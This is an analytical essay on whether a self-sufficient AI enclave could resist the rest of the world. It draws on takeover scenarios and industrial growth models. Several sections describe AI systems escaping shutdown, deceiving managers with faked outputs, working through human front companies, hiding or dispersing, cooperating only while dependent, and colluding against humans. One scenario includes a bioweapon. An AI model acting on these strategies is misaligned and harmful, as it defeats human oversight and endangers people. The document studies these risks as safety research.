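# Could a self-sufficient AI enclave defend itself against the rest of the world?

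## What it means for an enclave to be self-sufficient and to be defensible

An AI enclave is a territory or set of sites where AI systems run the industry and take orders from no outside government. It might be an island with its own mine and power station, a fenced industrial park in a desert, or a dozen factories in different countries under one management. Nobody has built one. Enclaves matter in AI safety because they would be hard to switch off. A data centre on a public grid stops when somebody cuts the power, and one that buys its chips abroad runs down when deliveries end. An enclave that made its own power, chips and robots would keep running. It is a separate question whether it could survive if the rest of the world tried to cut off its supplies or bomb it.

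The usual worry concerns misaligned AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The term covers an early chatbot that produced threats against a user, and would also cover a system that resisted shutdown to keep pursuing a goal nobody gave it. According to the same report, people lose control of an AI system only if it has the capabilities to undermine that control, a propensity to use those capabilities, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. An enclave presupposes all three, but not necessarily misalignment, because a person could also direct an AI system to escape control, and an enclave might have human sponsors. Whether the AI is misaligned matters a good deal to whether governments decide to act, but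 hardly matters to the physical side of the question, because a chip factory without spare parts stops either way.

The outside world is everyone and everything the enclave does not control, including people, states, firms and other AI systems. The enclave would therefore not be the only side with AI. The coalition is the part of the outside world that acts together against the enclave.

### Self-sufficiency

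Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI*, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Her test considers a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

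An enclave would first need to maintain its power supply. Generators, cables, cooling systems and buildings all decay, so robots would have to inspect, repair and eventually replace them just to keep the existing AI systems running. Cotra expects that the AI population could grow at first by making its software more efficient and running more copies on the same hardware, but that these gains would run out. Further growth would require robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. This work would in turn require industries that make chip-factory equipment and the machine tools that cut parts for turbines and robots. Over longer periods, the population would also have to find substitutes for materials that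 ran short and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

At present people do much of this work. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a think-tank study of the American labour supply, notes that wiring, cooling and commissioning a data centre requires electricians, pipefitters and welders. A post by AI Impacts, a research group, makes the same point about chips. It estimates that a graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most AI runs, lasts about five to seven years. Only a few firms, spread across the world, carry out each step in making a replacement, and their engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. AI Impacts concluded that an AI system which killed everyone today would doom itself. That conclusion is sound for AI that depends on the grid and the present chip industry, but partial remedies are possible. For instance, chips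 wired directly to solar panels would keep running after the grid failed.

Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be capable of running a power station long before anyone lets them, and she expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the production chain and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. Here, the same idea is applied to a bounded territory, so an enclave is self-sufficient if it can maintain, repair and reproduce all its own machines and computers without labour or goods from outside its borders.

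### The dispute over timing

In her January post, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in Asterisk magazine, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

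Lee's main reason is that physical things take longer than software. Six years earlier, he had visited a university campus to watch Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they were about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots are a much harder problem. Their hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands, and their bodies wear out sooner. A prototype may need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Even after somebody builds a robot with all the needed qualities, Lee estimates it would take ten to twenty years to produce a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. To show the importance of know-how, he imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving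 the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks that robots are of little use today mostly because their "brains" are poor. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so a sufficiently capable AI system would have robots available to control. She expects firms to automate the software and physical sides of AI production in parallel, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand and whoever expands them will profit. AI systems could acquire the know-how by training on the jobs themselves, or they could become good enough at learning to work from textbooks and trial and error. She also thinks it possible that very capable AI systems could design tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines and use those instead of robots. Lee does not rule that out but suspects it would take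 decades.

Lee and Cotra both argue from analogy, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production chain and count the people in it. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Some of Lee's evidence also applies poorly to an enclave. Starship's robots spread slowly in part because margins were thin, but an enclave that could not hire people would have no cheaper labour to compare its robots with. His points about hands and durability still apply. Cotra's forecast depends on profit-seeking firms automating an industry that spans many countries, and an enclave would inherit only the part inside its own borders. A self-sufficient enclave should therefore come later than a self-sufficient AI population in the world at large, unless somebody deliberately builds a compact version of the whole chain.

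Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the machines would still need shortly before they needed none. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could get by with a few thousand humans. Lee does not, because the last 1% of the work is scattered across the world. If the supply chain needs a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He suggested tens of millions, then declined to commit to a number. The number matters here because an AI system might plausibly pay, persuade or coerce a few thousand people, who would fit in a company town. Doing the same with tens of millions, the population of a country, would be harder.

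### Why the absence of humans is the wrong test

Cotra devised her test to forecast when AI systems could survive human extinction, and it works for that purpose. But it misleads in two directions when used to judge whether an enclave could hold out.

A test of self-sufficiency that assumes everyone else has died is in one respect too easy. Nobody would be left to bomb power stations, and every mine, warehouse of spare parts and idle factory would be free to use. An enclave would have only what lay inside its borders, and its neighbours would be alive and possibly hostile. It would also need to be defensible, meaning able to stay self-sufficient while others try to prevent it.

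An enclave can be self-sufficient without being defensible. Suppose that each year it can build new machines equal to a share *g* of its stock, while a share *w* wears out. To maintain its size in peace, it needs *g* to be at least *w*. If attackers destroy a further share *h* each year, it needs *g* to be at least *w* + *h*, and a blockade that cuts off some material would also lower *g*. An enclave that loses 10% of its machines to wear each year and can rebuild 15% is comfortably self-sufficient, but it could not sustain bombing that destroyed more than another 5% a year. Real attackers would need to destroy less than that, because they would target the one furnace or lithography plant on which the rest depends. A barely self-sufficient economy would also have little to spare. Cotra notes in a later Planned Obsolescence post that when machines can first run a sector unaided, removing the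 humans would still cause output to fall catastrophically.

The test is too hard in another respect, because an enclave can survive while relying on people. Bengio and colleagues note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a rogue AI which still depended on human labour could pay individuals or firms to do tasks for it, or covertly influence political leaders. Cotra concedes that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical work. An enclave with willing suppliers may last for years without being self-sufficient, though it becomes vulnerable when they stop supplying it.

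### Four ways to survive

An enclave could survive by staying hidden. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters" that human allies own on paper, making it hard for the authorities to detect. But AI Impacts argues that people could notice an AI system starting to make semiconductors or run its own grid far more easily than they could tell whether it was deceiving them about its goals. If that is right, becoming self-sufficient would tend to reveal the enclave.

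Once found, an enclave might still survive sanctions and blockade if it already makes what it needs, or holds enough stock to last until it can. The working life of a processor gives a rough idea of how long a store of chips would last. To survive bombs and missiles, the enclave could harden its sites by burying them, armouring them or surrounding them with active defences. It could also disperse production over so many sites that no single strike would stop it.

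An enclave might also survive because nobody chooses to attack it. Governments may hesitate because the site looks like an ordinary business, or because they need it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI system but be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative to what the system does. Fallback systems and people who still know the work would make stopping it less disruptive. Governments may hesitate out of fear too, since an enclave might threaten catastrophic retaliation, that is, mass harm to its attackers in a war it would still lose.

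Of these four, concealment is enough by itself for as long as it lasts. Once discovered, the enclave has to survive both being cut off from supplies and being attacked, and for each it can rely on its own strength or on the coalition's unwillingness to try. It needs enough protection at every stage of its growth, but the mix can change from one stage to the next. A small site full of imported machinery could not withstand a blockade, but it might go unnoticed or have useful customers. A large site could not hide, but it might be safe without hiding.

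Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, gives the fullest account of such stages, though his subject is machine industry in space. He expects early sites to source bulk materials locally but import precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts, and to close the remaining gaps in local production only later. He starts from Saklakov's decision model, in which humans shut an AI system down with some probability *p* at each step, and the system can accept a one-off loss *C* to remove that risk by force. Potapov adds that both quantities change over time. The probability *p* falls as the system relies less on infrastructure that humans control, and *C* is high early on because a conflict would cut off parts that the system cannot yet make. He infers that an ambitious AI system would do better to cooperate while it is dependent.

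That inference is qualitative, and it holds less well on the ground than in space. A factory on Earth that no longer needs imports is still within reach of aircraft and missiles, so its *p* need not approach zero. The outside world can also foresee the decline in *p*, which gives it a reason to attack preventively, before the target grows stronger. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that an AI system may be unable to show that it will not exploit its strength later. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it grows stronger.

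An enclave that is fairly safe in most stages can still be likely to fall if it is very vulnerable in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enclave passes through three stages, and that in each the outside world has a 50% chance of finding it, a 50% chance of acting if it does, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it acts. The enclave then has a one in eight chance of falling in each stage and about a two in three chance of surviving all three. Now suppose the outside world is certain to find it in the middle stage, when construction is most visible, and the chances of acting and succeeding there rise to 90% each. The enclave's chance of surviving all three stages drops to roughly one in seven.

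No government has ever tried to subdue such an enclave, so nobody can replace those invented numbers with measured ones. The evidence comes from cases and models that resemble it in some respects. Written scenarios describe how AI systems might seize and hold territory, but their writers decide the outcome. Economists' growth models help estimate how short an enclave's doubling time (the time in which its stock of machines doubles) would have to be for it to catch up with the world's industry, and combat models relate the size and quality of two forces to the outcome. Both depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. The record of sanctions, blockades and bombing is evidence about real industry, but in countries that also had to feed their populations. Satellites and other sensors have found secret construction before, and known engineering limits apply to sites at sea, in remote regions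 or in space, whoever operates them.

Whether governments would act together is harder to study. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such games show which disagreements come up, but the players lose nothing if they choose badly. Past coalitions faced real losses, but their enemies were human. Deterrence theory is limited in the same way, because it was developed for states whose leaders could die in the war they threatened, and an AI system with copies elsewhere might have much less to lose.

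## Scenarios in which AI systems hold territory against humans

Several writers have described, step by step, how AI systems might gain and keep control of land or buildings. Writing out such a scenario tests whether it is coherent, because the writer has to explain where the electricity comes from, who owns the land and why the police stay away, and may find no good explanation. A scenario that explains all of this can still be very unlikely.

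In *AI 2027*, probably the best known of these stories, Kokotajlo and Lifland say their team repeatedly scrapped their draft and started again until they had a version they thought plausible. This process removes contradictions but not errors that every draft shares, and they admit that much of the story is guesswork. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

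Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely to happen exactly as described. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. But a different sequence could lead to the same outcome, so refuting one step rules out only that scenario. Planners can still use scenarios that are unlikely to happen exactly as described. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* compares several futures on six scales, including security and international cooperation, to help policymakers prepare. CFG, a European think tank, notes that there is still no standard framework for using foresight to govern technology.

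*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system releases a virus, and estimates the damage at $120 trillion by counting $50,000 for each death. This figure is not adjusted for the probability of the scenario.

### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes explains why AI systems would want territory. He asks whether they could defeat humans, leaving aside why they might try. He assumes they can do whatever a person working remotely could do, without assuming superintelligence, and their strength comes from their numbers. He also assumes that training the first system takes 10^30 calculations and that running a copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. That is about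 6% of the world's working-age population.

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the Cold Takes essay was suspicious of this number and checked it by estimating how much text a language model could write for the cost of training it. The estimate was roughly as much text as the model learned from, give or take a factor of ten. Since GPT-3 learned from a significant fraction of the text on the internet, the commenter largely accepted that the population could be very large, but expected it to level off as developers ran out of new text.

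Karnofsky writes that if the AI systems' intentions became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers stood, however many AI copies were running. The AI systems would therefore need at least one property, which he calls an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories, make plans, and build robots and weapons undisturbed.

AI systems could get a headquarters in several ways. They might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later, and give them valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The allies would rent servers and buy the property in their own names, so the headquarters would legally belong to humans. Or the AI systems might take over a company's servers from within and fake the output that its managers expected to see. If they already operated drones and other military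 equipment, they might defend a piece of land themselves or make a deal with a government to help them defend it.

The headquarters would then earn money and spend it on more land, computers and factories. In time it might have enough weapons and human friends that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People would see that those running the site wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, but they might not know how dangerous it was. If they found out, the AI systems could move underground or split up among many sites, in some cases hiding on other people's hardware.

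Karnofsky doubts that restricting AI to a few machines would remove the danger. Anyone who could rent enough computing power could still create a large population of AIs, and to outsiders this might look like a few people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

Karnofsky calls the whole account speculative and offers it as a set of examples. His headquarters survives first by looking legal and then by making governments hesitate. For the question of defensibility, the account's main gap is supplies. The headquarters buys land and computers, and Karnofsky doesn't explain how it would survive an embargo or blockade. A huge population of AI systems might well fit in a small underground space, but the mines and chip factories needed to replace their hardware would not.

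*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-specialist, finds other gaps. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The post also cites an estimate that computing costs halve every two and a half to four years, which would reduce the cost to between $150 billion and $750 billion by 2036. The post predicts that a government would fund and direct the run because it would still be so expensive. It is also unclear what hundreds of millions of new workers would do. New products need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, and a manager at a commodity trading firm suddenly given a million staff could not organise them. The first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

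The post still considers an AI takeover plausible, and it describes a possible AI headquarters in more detail than Karnofsky does. The headquarters could be a bunker, a partly automated moon base, or a set of servers scattered through a company that mines, refines and ships metals. The most concrete suggestion is a site built by a government. Two blocs racing for advanced AI would each fear sabotage and air strikes, so each might move its research to a place like a Soviet closed city, with its own power supply and missile defenses. A misaligned system could then take over the site. This is more plausible than a bunker that an AI builds in secret, because governments have built such places before. But governments have also kept the plans and posted their own guards, so the AI system would first have to win over or remove the people inside.

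### If the AI systems elsewhere do not join in

Karnofsky's scenario of an AI headquarters depends heavily on supposing that humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. Once the headquarters went on the offensive, AI systems around the world would help it. Humans could shut down the helpers they noticed, but they might then get little use out of their own servers and robots, and the headquarters could end up with more resources than everybody else.

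Suppose the headquarters runs 5% of the world's AI systems, a number invented for illustration. If the other 95% work loyally for the coalition, the headquarters is outnumbered 19 to 1. If the coalition distrusts half of its systems and turns them off, the headquarters is still outnumbered more than 9 to 1. The two sides are equal in number only when the coalition can rely on about one in nineteen of its systems. A headquarters opposed by loyal AI systems is therefore in a very different position from the one Karnofsky describes.

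In the LessWrong comments on the Cold Takes essay, one reader asked how AI systems belonging to different owners would come to trust each other. The reader argued that companies would use AI to supervise AI, and that most methods two systems could use to check each other's intentions would also help the supervisors. If the systems plotted by email, a human could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that this was outside the scope of his post, but that he would feel extremely nervous if safety depended on AI systems failing to team up when they could win together.

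Another commenter pointed out that hiding is risky even when it works, because while a hostile AI system waits, humans go on building new ones, any of which might overtake it. If it tries to stop them, it reveals itself. Someone replied by suggesting that ten weeks of quiet preparation might be enough. The commenter answered that seizing every computer in the world would still not give the AI system the robots it needed to replace human labour. The commenter guessed that it would need many thousands of them at the least, and building that many would itself warn people.

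Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes a related complaint about Kokotajlo and Lifland's story. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks they let the leading AI system gain enormous powers without letting everybody else's defences improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then. He says this holds only if the leading AI does not control the authorities that run local physical security, cannot hack all their defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

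A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* answered that AI systems would design those defences. In *AI 2027* the best systems are all allied with one another, so they could build the defences badly or not at all. Hundreds of competing AI companies might not help either if they all trained their systems by similar methods on similar data. This is a good answer for the world of *AI 2027*, but it assumes that no capable system stays on the human side. If one does, the coalition can use it to check the others' work.

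TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* lists the dangerous abilities a scenario of this kind requires and charts them over time. This is useful for testing whether AI systems have those abilities, but not whether systems with different owners and goals would choose to cooperate.

### Robotics companies at war with their governments

In the next scenario, people run the enclave and companies do the killing. It is scenario 3b in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The paper presents its scenarios as possibilities that people can avoid.

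The scenario starts with AI companies automating most of their own research in 2025. By 2027 humanoid robots can do almost any human job, and by 2029 private fleets of robots mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. The paper is dated September 2025, so the first step had less than four months left to happen on time. The 2029 date is at least as doubtful, since Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when machines could do without people. The scenario's logic would still hold if these steps came twenty years later, but governments would have that time to prepare.

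From then on, politics decides most of what happens:

- Governments feel threatened, but robotics policy becomes a party issue and legislatures cannot agree on a law. More authoritarian states effectively nationalise their robotics industries.
- Employees come to see their company as their protector. Those who side with the government resign, which leaves a more hostile workforce behind. The companies build more robots than their customers want.
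- Spy drones from an authoritarian country enter a company's site. The company destroys them, then attacks drone facilities in that country without permission.
- The company's own government sends in the police. Its executives launch a secret cyberattack on that government, partly to make it keener to fight the foreign country. The government traces the attack and uses military force.
- Other robotics companies take the attacked company's side, and civil wars break out in many countries at once.
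- One company develops a biological weapon and a private vaccine. It releases the pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine. The bargaining fails, and most people die.

In the story, the authoritarian states have the same robots but no company war, because they acted before the companies could resist. Critch and Tsimerman don't recommend nationalisation, and companies elsewhere arm themselves partly out of fear of those states. Still, private self-sufficiency becomes dangerous in the story only where a government leaves it alone for several years. The solidarity among companies is also a choice that suits the plot, since competitors could just as well accept a government contract to help subdue the rebel.

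3b also does not show that a self-sufficient company could defend itself. The company with the pathogen has self-sufficient industry, but its defence fails. It resorts to the pathogen out of desperation after a government attacks yet another robotics firm, and then fails to secure its safety with the vaccine. Buterin's arguments also bear on the ending. By his own rough estimate, cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty, provided people install the equipment in advance.

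### Territory held by consent

Critch and Tsimerman also describe an automated zone that nobody has to defend at first. In scenario 3d, a strong social taboo stops general-purpose AI systems from doing anything that affects people who haven't agreed to it. Companies and rich individuals respond by building "AGI facilities", which only consenting people may enter and where AI systems operate robots without direct supervision. The facilities run businesses outside through human employees, who carry out instructions. The conflict starts outside the facilities, when an AI system at a social media company bribes and frightens somebody into copying the code of a more general system. A world war follows, and the AI systems win it with the help of human supporters. They build a self-contained economy only after winning, whereas Karnofsky's AI systems have their headquarters before victory.

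In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario in which an AI system gains territory by offering its services to governments. The American president orders the shutdown of a misaligned system named Agent-4, but copies have already escaped. Agent-4 leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that any government with enough computers can run it. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them catch up with the United States.

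Washington threatens the countries hosting Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. It also offers a share in 15% of American AI computing power to countries that let inspectors search their data centres. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. As tensions rise, many hosts let Agent-4 aim their drones and missiles.

Agent-4's hosts already have power stations and armies, so it doesn't need an industry of its own. But it depends on its hosts, and at least at the start they can shut it down. Even allied with a powerful Chinese AI system, it would probably lose an all-out war, and the two systems estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They settle for a deal with a rival AI system aligned with the United States, under which they get three quarters of outer space and leave Earth alone.

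The main author thought the deal could plausibly hold or collapse into world war. He chose the first ending largely because it was easier to model, so it is poor evidence that a real coalition would make peace. He is also unsure whether inspectors could recognise Agent-4 on a server if it tried to disguise itself. If they could not, the American offer would lose much of its purpose. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

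*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) offers some support for the idea of host countries. It hypothesizes that governments at war will give AI systems riskier powers, and that this is most likely in fragile states with long conflicts, where AI could fill gaps in administration, intelligence and decision-making. It acknowledges that AI might also strengthen such a state by improving its records and reducing corruption. Fragile states may be the easiest hosts to win over, but they would be poorly equipped to defend an enclave. Most of the hosts that the AI Futures Project names are large countries with strong armies.

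Economists have begun to consider what would happen if human and AI economies existed side by side. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that the two might fight over energy, land and minerals, but the rest of its analysis assumes that humans avoid an AI takeover. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI system that can trade with humans or steal from them, and concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once. Its bleakest case is a powerful system with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An enclave that still bought parts from its neighbours would have such a stake, but might lose it once it became self-sufficient.

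### Premises that measurement or history could test

Each scenario contains claims that somebody could check without waiting for an enclave to appear.

| Scenario | Premise | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's headquarters | Developers can run hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level system | Training and running costs of current models |
| | Human allies can buy land and build factories without revealing whom they serve | Past cases of front companies and secret construction |
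| | AI systems with different owners can coordinate unnoticed | Experiments in which several systems work under supervision |
| | Governments hesitate to attack a small but dangerous opponent | Past crises involving small armed states |
| Critch and Tsimerman's companies | Robots can mine and manufacture enough to replace themselves | The human labour left at each stage of production |
| | Legislatures do nothing about a company with military power | The history of trading companies with private armies |
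| | Staff and rival firms side with a company against the state | Past mutinies, strikes and nationalisations |
| AI Futures Project's host nations | Countries accept sanctions as the price of a powerful ally | The record of sanctions, and government exercises |
| | Inspectors can recognise a forbidden model | Trials against models that try to disguise themselves |

History is a loose guide to several of these scenarios. Soldiers in a trading company's private army could desert, but a robot fleet might not. Experiments on coordination will also fail to detect systems that behave well because they know they are being watched.

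Some premises in these scenarios conflict. The AI headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario has to look like an ordinary business while it grows, but it can make governments hesitate only if they know it is dangerous. The faster its industry can grow, the less time it will spend too big to hide but too weak to deter an attack.

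## Growth models: could a small enclave catch up with the world's industry?

An enclave that could neither hide from its attackers nor deter them might still become safe by growing until its industry was as large as theirs. Growth models can roughly estimate how long that would take. They treat industry as a stock of machines that makes more machines, so the time depends on how far behind the enclave starts and how quickly each side's industry doubles.

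### Why larger economies might pull away

Tom Davidson asked a similar question about countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He begins with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work. Today an economy cannot turn extra output into extra workers, but after AGI it could use that output to build chips and robots, which would produce more output to build still more of them. He therefore thinks growth would accelerate as an economy got larger, though he notes that most economists don't expect much acceleration.

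He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting output and t is time. An economy follows this curve if its growth rate is proportional to its output, with k as the constant of proportionality, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The formula gives infinite output when t reaches 1/(kY0), because the denominator is then zero, so the model must break down some time before then.

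Suppose two isolated economies have the same k, but one starts twice as large. By the time the model predicts infinite size for the larger one, which is impossible in reality, the smaller one has only doubled. An economy that started at 1/400 the size of the larger one would have grown by 0.25% in the same time.

Davidson's argument favours economies that are already large. In his model, an enclave that starts 400 times smaller than the outside world can overtake it only if the enclave's k is more than 400 times as high, which means it must already be growing faster on the first day. That is possible if the enclave automates first, since the outside world's output now doubles only about every 30 years.

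Trade makes catching up even harder. Countries that trade draw on each other's inputs, so an enclave competes with whole trading blocs rather than single countries. In Davidson's example, the United States has 25% of world output and every country gets the new technology at once. If the United States goes it alone, the other 75% can trade among themselves and outgrow it. A breakaway therefore needs more than 50% of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States or China might reach that share by leading in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already have it. A small enclave would start well below that threshold. The threshold would be lower if the outside world split into blocs that refused to trade with each other, because the enclave would then only have to be larger than the largest bloc.

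Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. That is reasonable because he asks whether a country could come to dominate without aggression. But military intervention is the main danger for an enclave, since the outside world would have years to watch it grow.

### A company against the world

An appendix to the Forethought analysis considers a single company, which is closer to an enclave. The company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, then has to build up more physical capital than the rest of the world before a rival catches up. Davidson supposes, generously by his own account, that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company couldn't buy enough capital to overtake it, so its capital would have to reproduce itself. Doubling once a month for nine months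 would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

Davidson would bet against growth that fast immediately after AGI, when he estimates that physical capital would double about once a year. He later added that he should have considered the AI systems that exist just after a software intelligence explosion. He now finds fast enough doubling more plausible, but he gives no new figure. Overall, he thinks a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

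Without the nine-month deadline, the same numbers give a time to parity. Let *W* and *E* be the sizes of the outside world's industry and the enclave's, and let dW and dE be their doubling times. If both grow exponentially, they are equal when

E × 2^(t/dE) = W × 2^(t/dW)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for t gives

t = log2(W/E) / (1/dE − 1/dW)

The numerator is how many doublings the enclave is behind, and the denominator is how many it gains each year. If *W*/*E* is 400, the enclave is 8.6 doublings behind.

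| Enclave doubles every | World doubles every 30 years | World doubles every 2 years | World doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 6 months | 4.4 years | 5.8 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 year | 8.9 years | 17.3 years | never |
| 2 years | 18.5 years | never | never |

An enclave's starting size matters less than its growth rate. A real enclave might begin with $10 billion of capital rather than $1 trillion. It would then be 40,000 times smaller than the outside world, but the smaller start adds only 6.6 doublings to the gap. With a one-year doubling time, it would reach parity in about 16 years if the outside world kept growing at its present pace. A change in either side's doubling time can have a much larger effect than the difference in starting capital, and an enclave that grows no faster than the outside world never catches up.

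Parity is also a stricter condition than survival, because a defender may be able to hold out with much less industry than its attackers.

### How quickly could automated industry double?

The most detailed estimates are in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out, then calculates the fastest that the industries as a whole could grow if they reinvested everything they made. He assumes no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.

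Such an economy would double in 1.2 years if factories kept their present hours, or in about ten and a half months if they ran day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder then accounts for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays, which raise the second figure to 1.2 years. Machinery would make up 17% of the fastest-growing economy's output, compared with 1.1% of American output today, while robots would account for only 1.4%.

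These calculations use production methods designed around human workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods from any period since 1947. His central estimate falls to between four and eight months. The fourth part considers energy as a limit, since a power system cannot reproduce itself faster than it generates the energy needed to build it. Binder designs a solar grid of flimsy panels meant to last one year, and finds that it could double in between ten days and a month, even counting the factories that make it. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet produces at scale. Chips and robots have longer supply chains than panels, and Binder thinks they could limit growth more.

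Other estimates for current technology are similar. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, tentatively estimates that the first doublings of self-replicating robots would take about a year each, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling every week.

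Measured doubling times vary much more. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Output of humanoid robots doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, but it had reached only about 16,000 a year, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots doubled every ten months. Output of robotic arms, which factories have bought in large numbers for decades, took about eight years to double. A surge in demand like those for tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine, which Denain and Rivière also studied, might cut the doubling time for arms, drones and wheeled robots to 10–16 months.

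These figures are not doubling times for an enclave. A robot maker can double its output quickly because it can place larger orders with thousands of existing suppliers. Even with these suppliers, Denain and Rivière found a bottleneck in precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and usually more than two years in the West. On the other hand, they assume that people run everything, and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

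So a one-year doubling time is a reasonable figure to calculate with, but nobody has observed an industrial economy doubling that fast. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Some economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) argues that weak links would restrain any explosion, because the tasks that machines do badly slow down the ones they do well.

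### When the outside world automates too

If an enclave doubled every year, the outside world would probably copy it. Binder argues that somebody always would, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. The first column of the parity table instead assumes that the outside world carries on as it does now.

A large economy cannot switch to rapid growth at once, because it has too many shops and offices and too few plants that make machines and metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy output in the United States, which Binder uses as a stand-in for the size of the economy, would take roughly four years to double and about two more to double again. The economy would then approach its maximum growth rate.

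Suppose the outside world followed that path, and the enclave started at the same time with 1/400 as much industry. Suppose the enclave also had the ideal mix of factories from the beginning and doubled every year. After six years it would have grown 64-fold and the outside world fourfold, so the gap would have shrunk from a factor of 400 to a factor of 25. If both sides then doubled every year, the gap would stay at a factor of 25.

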